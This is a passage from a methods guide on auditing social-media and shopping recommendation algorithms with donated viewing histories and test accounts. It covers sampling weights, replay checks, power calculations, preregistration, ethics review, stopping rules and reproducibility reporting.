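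Weighting will work less well on real data, because researchers cannot measure every trait that affects both joining and exposure, and no weight can represent a group that always refuses to join. Even the 7,700 had agreed to answer surveys. Weighting also cannot undo the effect of being watched, which is one reason *Exposed* (2025), a study of online tracking, treats its estimates as lower bounds.

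Selective participation may distort relationships between variables less than averages. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Ernesto de León, whose team asked about 4,600 members of a random Dutch sample to donate data. The 500 or so who did were older, better educated, more skilled with technology and more trusting of science than the sample as a whole. But the links between people's characteristics and how they used news sites, social media and search engines were often similar in both groups, although some changed direction. This is a reason to trust the planned panel more on whether older people see more health videos than on how many Dutch adults see them. Even the age comparison needs caution, because the talk concerned how people use services, not what the services show them.

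### From the panel to test accounts and back

A donated history can make a test account behave like a particular person. For TikTok, the procedure would be:

1. Sort the donated histories into types, such as heavy news viewers or people who watch a lot about health, and draw some at random from each type.
2. Open four accounts for each history. Two are identical, one declares a different age and one a different gender. Replay the same videos on all four, for as long as the donor watched each one.
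3. Request each account's data from TikTok and check which views it recorded.
4. Collect the next 200 recommendations on every account without playing them.

The difference between the two identical accounts sets the noise floor for the other two. Drawing histories by type overrepresents the rare ones. Far-right histories made up 1.1% of Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample but 93 of the 125 histories that the bots replayed. The team must therefore weight each type by its real share before reporting an overall average.

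The team can check the replay against the donor's own record. Suppose 15% of the next videos the donor received were about health, compared with 12% on the replayed account and 2% on a new one. The replay then reproduces (12 − 2)/(15 − 2) = 77% of the difference between the donor and a new account. If it reproduced only 20%, the team should not use the account to draw conclusions about people like the donor. Some loss is likely because the donor's older history is missing and videos disappear from TikTok. The team should replay each file within days of receiving it, before more videos disappear.

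Test accounts can then explain differences in the panel. If women's feeds contain more health videos than men's, researchers can replay the same histories on test accounts and change only the declared gender. This shows how much of the gap comes from declared gender and how much from the histories.

The panel in turn shows how much an effect found on test accounts matters. If watching many sleep videos raises the share of supplement videos by 10 points, but only 3% of the panel watch that many, the average effect across the panel is about 0.3 points, though it is still 10 points for that 3%.

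Replaying a donor's viewing history on a new account needs separate consent. The platform already has the donor's data, but a new account that watches the same sequence of videos could reveal that the donor is in a study. Some donors may accept the plugin but refuse the replay.

### Before the data arrive

The team should preregister its plan, as Gauthier and colleagues did in the American Economic Association's trial registry. For each subject area, the plan should state the estimand, the measure, the sample size, the rules for excluding accounts and people, and the main analysis.

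Choosing the measure in advance matters because the choice can change the conclusion. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared the hashtags in feeds from different countries. On the Jaccard index, control accounts in the United States shared 25–38% of hashtags, and accounts in most other countries were about a tenth as similar. The paper then counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched, even partly. On this measure, the American accounts scored 80–90% and most of the others about 65%. The effect of location could therefore look overwhelming or moderate in the same data, depending on the measure.

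A pilot of two or three weeks then measures the noise floor for each service and sets the number of accounts. The Instacart formula, turned round, gives

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / gap)²

where n is the number of histories and σ is the spread between accounts with the same history. If the team wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points and the pilot finds a spread of 5, it needs 44 histories, or 176 accounts. Morosini and colleagues lost 26% of their planned accounts at sign-up on X, and at that rate the team would have to try to open about 240. If the spread is 10 points, it needs 175 histories, and should probably settle for detecting only larger differences. The pilot data should not count towards the final result.

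The pilot should also test whether each account appears to be in the intended country. Researchers use proxy servers to set an account's apparent location, but the reproduction team found on TikTok that some of these servers were not in the country they were supposed to be in. The team suspected that this contributed to the bans on its accounts.

An ethics committee and the university's data-protection officer should review the whole plan before the pilot, because linked data from a plugin, a survey and a donated file can identify a person much more easily than data from any one of them. Participants should consent to each part separately. Test accounts should watch and search but avoid contact with people. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) recommends ethics review and a later explanation to any real user who interacts with a fake account. If a test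 needs likes, the team can like videos that are already very popular and undo the likes afterwards, as the TikTok reproduction team did.

That team also concluded that Article 40(12) permits test accounts that break a platform's terms, provided the research concerns systemic risks. The European Commission's decision on X did not settle whether this is correct, so the university's lawyers should check.

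### Platform changes and reasons to stop

A platform can change its algorithm during a study, as Meta did in 2020. To detect some of these changes, the team should have a few accounts repeat the same searches, baskets and viewing sessions every day throughout the study. If the results for all these accounts shift on the same date while the search terms and histories stay the same, the team should analyse the periods before and after separately. It should also keep dated copies of the platforms' terms, announcements and published code, and record which version of its own software collected each page.

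The team should also save posts as soon as they appear. The TikTok figures for missing posts in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* include all posts that users or moderators had removed in the months before the researchers queried the official interface.

The registered plan should state when the team will stop:

- If a check finds passwords, private messages or other forbidden data in the database, the team stops that collection and deletes the data before repairing the filter.
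- If participants report distress, or raters find a video that suggests immediate danger, the team follows the written emergency rule and the ethics committee decides whether that part continues.
- If a platform bans many more accounts in one group than another, the team ends the comparison, because the surviving accounts no longer match.
- If a company sends a legal demand, the person named in the plan pauses collection that day.

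A team should fix the end date of data collection in advance, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks, rather than stop when the results look promising. If there is no real effect, a team that tests its data after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first P value below 0.05 will still report an effect about 19% of the time.

### Reporting a study so that others can repeat it

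*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* shows how incomplete reporting makes an audit hard to reproduce. The link to one earlier study's code no longer worked, and another's code lacked a description of its database, which the researchers had to reconstruct. Some papers did not say how long accounts watched each video. These problems are not difficult to prevent, and the researchers recommend that auditors adopt the reproducibility practices of machine learning.

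A common model is the checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reproduces this checklist, in which researchers state whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, even if the code and data are not public. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a stricter version. Researchers fill in one row for each table and figure, and state separately whether the data are available and how much of the result others can reproduce. A software agent then checks the submitted code against those statements.

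That separation suits a study with private data. For the study planned here, the declaration might read:

| Result | Data | What an outsider can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Price differences between accounts | Public | Everything |
| Feeds of the test accounts | Public, with creators' names replaced by codes | The calculations, and the labels where videos are still online |
| Health videos in participants' feeds | Restricted | The regressions, but not the labels |

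Gauthier and colleagues similarly published their code, anonymised survey answers and the variables derived from people's feeds, but withheld usernames, the text of posts and the lists of followed accounts.

For the panel, readers also need to know how many people dropped out at each step and how they differed from those who stayed. A Nordic Council of Ministers report on 1,063 Danish YouTube users who donated their data includes this kind of analysis of response and drop-off at each stage. *Best practices for studies using digital data donation* (2025) sets out a workflow that runs from the target population to the analysis, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary. A team could use its stages as headings for the methods section.

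Recalculating a result from saved data shows whether the analysis was right, but finding out whether the result still holds means running the audit again, which takes much more work. The TikTok team spent about nine person-months over five months on one platform. At that rate, auditing Google, TikTok and one online shop would take about 27 person-months.

A smaller rerun is more realistic. The team can choose a few tests in advance and repeat them every three months with the same measures, including some on subjects that do not go out of date, such as cooking and sleep. The accounts in the original TikTok audit were set to look for videos about a sports event held that year, and a few years later TikTok was unlikely to recommend any.
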